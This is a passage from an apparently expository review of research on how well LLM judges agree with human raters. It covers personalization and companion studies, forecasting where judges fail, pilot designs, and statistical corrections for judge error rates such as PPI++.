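*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used real people's conversations with chatbots, but the ratings came from three crowd workers. The workers compared personalized answers with generic ones and rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better. Any two workers' ratings correlated at only 0.325 on average, while the best LLM judge's correlated with the human ratings at about 0.37. If those human ratings were averages across the three workers, another worker's ratings would have correlated with them at about 0.44, which would put the best judge not far behind an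 ordinary outsider. The open-weight judges did much worse.

The LLM judges also overestimated how much personalization improved an answer. Several open-weight judges gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, such as an interest in machine learning. These mentions made almost no difference to the crowd workers' scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored such answers 0.39 points lower on a five-point scale. When asked which facts about a user should influence an answer, each worker selected about 20% and the LLMs selected 40% to 60%.

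The workers can't tell us whether the users would have agreed. They were often unsure whether something an LLM had inferred about a user was true, for instance that someone who had asked for one translation was learning French. The user would have known, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that ideally the user should judge.

In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, a study of AI companions by Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026), LLMs played friends or romantic partners and rated their own conversations. These participants rated friendly conversations above romantic ones, while outside LLM judges did the reverse. This reversal isn't evidence about how people experience such conversations, because the participants were LLMs. The two groups also rated different qualities. The participants rated how understood and safe they felt in their roles, while the outside judges rated qualities such as responsiveness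 and clarity.

Two graduate students had 32 conversations with eight versions of the companions and rated the versions. These are the study's only first-person ratings by people. The students' ranking of the eight versions correlated at roughly 0.8 with the ranking from the LLMs' overall ratings. The rankings differed most clearly on the standard version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the students ranked seventh and the LLMs ranked fourth. With four conversations per version, that difference could easily be chance.

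Other studies report good agreement on personalization, but they don't test a judge against a user's own verdict. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), LLM judges decided which of two booking assistants a user would find more satisfying. When there was a clear winner, human annotators agreed with the judges 76.3% of the time and with one another 65.1% of the time. But the user was played by an LLM with an assigned personality, so there was no real person whose satisfaction could be compared with the judges' decisions.

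In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) gave a judge a written profile of the user along with each answer, and reported that the judge's scores aligned closely with human ratings. With a profile, part of the judge's task becomes comparing an answer with a description, as it does for cultural questions when the judge is given a written norm. The judge can make that comparison well even if the profile leaves out what the person cares about most.

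### Do examples of one person's choices help?

A judge could also learn about a person from their past verdicts. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 verdicts from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot answers and either preferred one or stayed neutral. The researchers also recorded the annotators' clicks and had them explain their decisions aloud afterwards. They then gave four LLMs, all now old, up to eight of one annotator's verdicts and asked them to predict others. The annotators were judging other people's conversations, so this tests whether a judge can learn one person's standard, not whether it can guess a user's private needs.

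| Judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, no examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Four models, all types and numbers of examples | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

Random guessing would get 33%. The last row somewhat overstates accuracy, because the researchers picked it from 64 combinations after seeing the results. Spoken explanations helped most, while records of clicks tended to lower accuracy.

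Some of the benefit came from using the annotator's own examples, which gave accuracy 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness than other annotators' examples did. But on average, the method did not significantly beat a rule that always guessed the annotator's most common verdict. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, which is when personal knowledge matters most, the LLMs predicted the verdict correctly only 36% to 37% of the time.

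It is unclear how much better any method could do, because the annotators never judged the same items twice. Lin and colleagues' experts often changed their scores after a few months, so even a person's own earlier verdicts may not perfectly predict their later ones. The LLMs were least accurate for annotators who often disagreed with the others and, on helpfulness, for those who often stayed neutral.

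## Can failure be forecast before people have rated much?

A forecast of failure can be about single items or a whole domain. Someone who already uses a judge on news summaries may want to know which 50 of 1,000 scores are probably wrong, so that people can recheck them. Someone considering a judge for letters of condolence needs to know whether it will work there. Being able to make the first forecast doesn't mean being able to make the second, because the rule for spotting risky summaries usually comes from summaries people have already rated.

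### Forecasting single items

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Jury-on-Demand, a system that learns when each of ten LLM judges is reliable. The judges, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. They scored summaries, as well as answers based on retrieved documents, for groundedness (whether the source supports the text), relevance and completeness.

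For each judge, task and criterion, a separate decision-tree model estimates the probability that the judge's score will be close to the human score. It uses only properties of the texts, such as their length, reading difficulty, topic, number of named entities and how much a summary shortens the original. The system then picks the judges with the highest probabilities for that item and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable judges.

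On the groundedness of retrieval-based answers, the adaptive jury's scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for the plain average of all ten. But a weighted average with the same weights for every item reached 0.65, so choosing judges item by item added only about 0.03. On the completeness of summaries, choosing judges this way added nothing, since the adaptive jury reached between 0.43 and 0.47, depending on its size, while a plain average of the best four or five judges reached 0.48.

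To test the forecasts on unfamiliar material, Li and colleagues left one dataset at a time out of the training. These are the taus on the dataset left out:

| Dataset left out | Criterion | Adaptive jury | Fixed jury | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Relevance | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | Relevance | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| MS MARCO | Relevance | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| DialSummEval | Groundedness | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
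| SummEval | Groundedness | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| TL;DR | Groundedness | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| UniSumEval | Groundedness | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The adaptive jury beat the fixed one on six of the seven datasets. Some of that gain may come from dropping weak judges, which doesn't require a forecast for each item. The adaptive jury also beat the best single judge on the same six datasets, but only by 0.01 to 0.03. That is still a decent result, because nobody could have known in advance which judge would be best.

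However, each held-out dataset shared its task and criterion with the training data, so this tested the system on new datasets within familiar domains. What it learned may not hold in other domains. For example, all the judges did worse on the groundedness of longer answers, apparently because people gave long answers the middle score more often. Short answers tended to be clearly grounded or clearly ungrounded, which is easier to judge. In a domain where long answers are either excellent or terrible, length would be a poor predictor of judge failure.

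In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) use features of a prompt to decide whether a person or an LLM should label it. This requires a different forecast, because a human label is worth its cost only if it is likely to be better than the judge's. When people disagree about an item, another person's label may be no better than the judge's. The best items to send to people are therefore those where the judge will probably fail and people will probably agree, such as the Java descriptions whose conciseness Claude Opus 4.8 misjudged.

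### Signals that need no human ratings

The easiest warning signs to obtain come from the judges themselves. One is the probability that a judge assigns to its own answer. *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (Ehara, 2026) tested this on 10,004 English sentences that two experts had sorted into the six levels of a European scale of language proficiency. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B labelled the same sentences.

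The judges' probabilities barely predicted where they would disagree with an expert. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.54 to 0.57, so given a random sentence on which judge and expert disagreed and another on which they agreed, the judge was less confident about the one they disagreed on 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ehara's alternative uses a small separate language model to place the sentences in a space where similar texts are close together. It finds the direction in which the judge's labels go from easy to hard and flags labels that don't fit. The AUC was hardly better, at 0.54 to 0.61, but 17 to 20 of the 20 most suspicious labels differed from the expert's, depending on the judge and the expert. Roughly half to two-thirds would have differed if the labels had been picked at random. Such a method can find a few likely errors for rechecking, but it can't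 sort all 10,000 sentences into safe and risky ones.

A judge's uncertainty can also shrink when it reasons before answering. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked at the probabilities that judges assigned to each score from 1 to 9. When GPT-4o reasoned first, the standard deviation of this distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale, while its accuracy on one benchmark barely changed (88.0% without reasoning, 87.4% with it). Llama 3.1 8B also became more certain, but its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. Both models are old, but the problem could be worse with newer judges that always reason first.

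Letting the judge express uncertainty may work better. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), LLMs answering questions about court opinions could choose "hard to say". They were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. This helps find contested items, but it won't reveal a judge that confidently applies the wrong standard, as the safety judges did when they ignored changes to their policy.

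Consistency is even weaker evidence. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the two small judges scored every answer three times and mostly gave the same scores, but they agreed poorly with people. Inconsistency doesn't always matter much either. When Li and colleagues removed the list of valid scores from the prompt, about 30% of scores changed by a point. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement or disagreement with the human score stayed the same on 439 of 495 items.

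Disagreement between judges can be more informative, as with the political texts on which coders disagreed among themselves and so did LLMs. But it misses errors that the judges share. Suppose two judges each get 20% of yes-or-no items wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of the items and are both wrong on only 4%. If they make the same errors, they never disagree and are both wrong on 20%. In the Chatbot Arena data, even when twelve judges agreed with each other, they often disagreed with the human voter.

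*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) combines several such checks to decide which judges are worth showing to experts. Five judges scored the feedback that two small models gave to dental hygiene students. On six of seven criteria, two of the locally run judges agreed with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. The checks also showed that some of the feedback had been cut off, and that one commercial judge reported hallucinations that no other judge found.

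No expert has graded the feedback, so it's unknown whether any of the five judges is accurate. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge this and propose expert grading as the last stage. This screening can eliminate a bad judge without expert grading, but a judge that passes may still make the same errors as the others.

### Forecasting a whole domain

Forecasting for a domain nobody has rated would require learning from many other domains. One could do this with a regression:

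gap = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + domain effect + judge effect + error

The gap is a judge's agreement with people in a domain minus the matched human baseline for that domain. The x's are features of the domain, such as whether anyone can check the answer, whether the standard is local to one culture, and whose verdict counts. If the coefficient for checkable answers were 0.10, judges' agreement relative to a held-out person's would be 0.10 higher in domains with checkable answers than in otherwise similar domains without them. The domain effects account for domains that are unusually hard for reasons the features don't capture, and the judge effects account for judges that are better in every domain.

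One could test whether the features forecast the gap by leaving out a domain, fitting the model to the rest, predicting the missing gap, and repeating this for every domain. The predictions should be closer to the actual gaps than the average gap of the other domains is. Each test must leave out all results from the domain, including those for other judges and prompts. Otherwise the model could use the features to identify the domain and predict a gap already in its training data. The people who code the features should not know how well the judges did.

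*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) is a small precedent. It used regression to explain LLMs' errors in labelling features of rituals. When a feature was present, adding properties of the labelling task to the regression raised the explained variance from 3.8% to 22.5%. The odds of detecting a feature were 90% lower if it had several categories than if it was a yes-or-no question, though some of that effect is chance, because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more categories. For absent features, 87% of the unexplained variation was between features and only 13% between rituals, so what the LLMs had to label mattered more than which text they read. All the tasks came from one project, so the study doesn't show whether the pattern would hold in another field.

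There is too little existing data on judges to run the full regression. The best source is the replacement test by Omar and colleagues, whose main table covers 11 text datasets. For each dataset, it gives the alpha among people and the alpha after the judge's label replaces one of three human labels. We calculated the correlations below from the table's rounded values for Gemini 3.1 Pro under the default prompt.

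The 11 datasets don't establish whether human agreement predicts the change after substitution. The correlation between the two is −0.29, with a 95% interval from about −0.76 to 0.37. A negative correlation would mean that the judge does worse, relative to people, where people agree more. Nine of the 11 changes lie between −0.06 and +0.07, so the result depends almost entirely on the other two, Persuasion (−0.25) and Loneliness (−0.33). The correlation becomes +0.31 without Loneliness, or −0.48 if Persuasion is left out instead.

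The two quantities also share a term, since the change is the alpha with the judge minus the alpha among people. When people happen to agree unusually well on a dataset, the change is lower, which pushes the correlation down. If the judge's agreement with individual people varied across datasets as much as human agreement does but was unrelated to it, the expected correlation would be about −0.71. A value of −0.29 is therefore hard to interpret, and the small sample makes it harder.

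The full regression would have the same problem if it used human agreement as a predictor, because the outcome subtracts a human baseline. Estimating the predictor from half the raters and the baseline from the other half would prevent the same random errors from entering both. He et al. used a similar split to select contested commit messages separately from scoring them. The real levels of agreement would still overlap, but this wouldn't distort the other features' coefficients as long as human agreement stayed in the model.

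A useful regression would need many more domains. An 80% chance of detecting a single feature requires about 29 domains if its correlation with the gap is 0.5, and about 85 if the correlation is 0.3. Testing several overlapping features would require more. Pooling published studies would provide enough domains, but the studies use different judges, scales and statistics, and many don't report a matched baseline.

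Better reporting could gradually fill this gap. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues propose that anyone who uses an LLM judge answer 45 questions on five cards, covering the context, the criteria, the development of the judge, the final setup and its evaluation. Users would report, among other things, the intended audience, whose values the criteria embed, whether the test set includes hard cases, and the model's version and date of access. Several of these answers could serve as predictors in the regression. The cards request baselines only "if any", so to supply the outcome they would also have to require studies to publish every rater's individual labels, from which others could calculate the matched baseline.

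### A small pilot

Until such data exist, the most reliable forecast for a new domain is a small pilot. One reasonable design, based on the methods described so far, has six steps:

1. Write the rubric and choose the people whose verdict counts. Decide how far below a held-out person the judge may score.
2. Draw about 100 items at random from the material that the judge will really see. This is often enough for a replacement test.
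3. Run several judges on these items, with the order of answers reversed and the prompt reworded. Drop any judge whose verdicts depend on such changes.
4. Have at least four people rate every item without seeing the judges' scores. Ask them to rate about 20 items again later, to separate carelessness from stable preferences.
5. Compare each remaining judge with the matched baseline and run the replacement test, in each important group of raters if there are enough of them.
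6. Separately test 20 or 30 items on which the local standard contradicts what a model would probably assume. Keep them out of the main averages, because they are deliberately unusual.

The last step matters because a random sample may contain too few such conflicts to expose a judge that ignores the local standard.

A pilot with 100 human-rated items can reveal a very poor judge, but it can't measure a judge's accuracy precisely. If 70 of the items are good and the judge accepts 90% of them, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If it rejects 80% of the 30 bad items, the margin is about 14 points. If the judge is later replaced, the same human ratings can be used to test the new model.

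### Correcting for a judge's errors

With the error rates from a pilot, one can correct an estimate for a much larger set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

true share of good answers = (share judged good + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 accepts 70% of answers, the corrected share of good answers is (0.7 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%.

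The correction is tiny here because the judge wrongly rejects about 7% of all answers and wrongly accepts about 6%, so the errors nearly cancel out. In a set where the same judge called only 30% of answers good, the corrected share of good answers would be 14%, because most of the answers would be bad and the judge wrongly accepts a fifth of bad answers.

The correction also adds uncertainty, since the error rates are estimates. If people rated 100 good and 100 bad answers, and the judge rated an unlimited number, the 95% interval around the 71% would run from about 65% to 78%. Having people rate 200 random answers and ignoring the judge would give nearly the same interval. Lee and colleagues show that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above roughly 0.85 before this method can beat using the same human effort for direct ratings. None of the seven judges they tested on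 Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The older GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval.

If the pilot includes too few bad answers, looking for more among those the judge rejected will over-represent the bad answers it caught. The judge's specificity will then look too high unless one reweights the sample. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten answers of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

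A similar method can decide whether a system is good enough to release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, using a stricter pass mark to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the limit is 25% bad answers and the judge above checks 10,000 answers. It flags 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, so it would flag 27.5% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. If these error rates were known exactly, a model would pass if the judge flagged fewer than about 26.8% of its answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 24%. If the error rates were estimated from 100 human-rated answers, 25 of them bad, the pass mark would be about 22.1%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 17%. A test based only on those 100 human ratings would require a failure rate below about 18%, so adding the judge's 10,000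 verdicts wouldn't help.

### Borrowed error rates

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them would require fewer human ratings, but the correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same between the pilot and the new material. A new domain can easily change both. The correction does allow the share of good answers to change.

Suppose the judge with a specificity of 0.8 rejects only half of the bad answers in a new domain, while its sensitivity stays at 0.9. It again calls 70% of answers good. The borrowed rates still give a corrected share of 71%, but the true share is (0.7 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.5 − 1), or 50%, and no one could detect the error from the judge's verdicts alone.

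Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such changes between school subjects. Mistral Large judged answers to test questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler summarizes the judge's quality with Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. On Gemma's answers, J was 0.40 in mathematics but only 0.09 in biology. On Qwen's biology answers, it was 0.38.

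The correction also divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. When J is 0.1, a one-percentage-point error in the share judged good becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share.

In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this apparent deficit to 33 points. The 95% interval was 19 to 49 points, so the wrong result still looked statistically certain. In mathematics, where the two models were almost tied, applying the same error rates to both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit from 4.6 to 8.9 points.

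A safer method, PPI++, starts from the human ratings of each model and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human average in the pilot + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average in the pilot)

Suppose people accept 74% of the pilot answers, while the judge accepts 73% of those and 70% of all answers. The pilot answers are then probably a little better than the rest, and with a λ of 0.7, the estimate falls from 74% to about 72%. λ shrinks as the judge gets weaker, so a useless judge barely changes the human average. In Fiedler's biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at about 15 points. The method also requires human ratings for every model, which removes most of the saving from borrowed rates.

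Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with their uncertainty, and measuring J separately for each model under comparison. It makes sense to measure J separately for each domain too. Checking whether J has changed in a new domain requires some human ratings from that domain. Even when J looks stable, a shared correction can give the wrong answer, as it did in the mathematics comparison, where the difference in J between the two models was not statistically significant.
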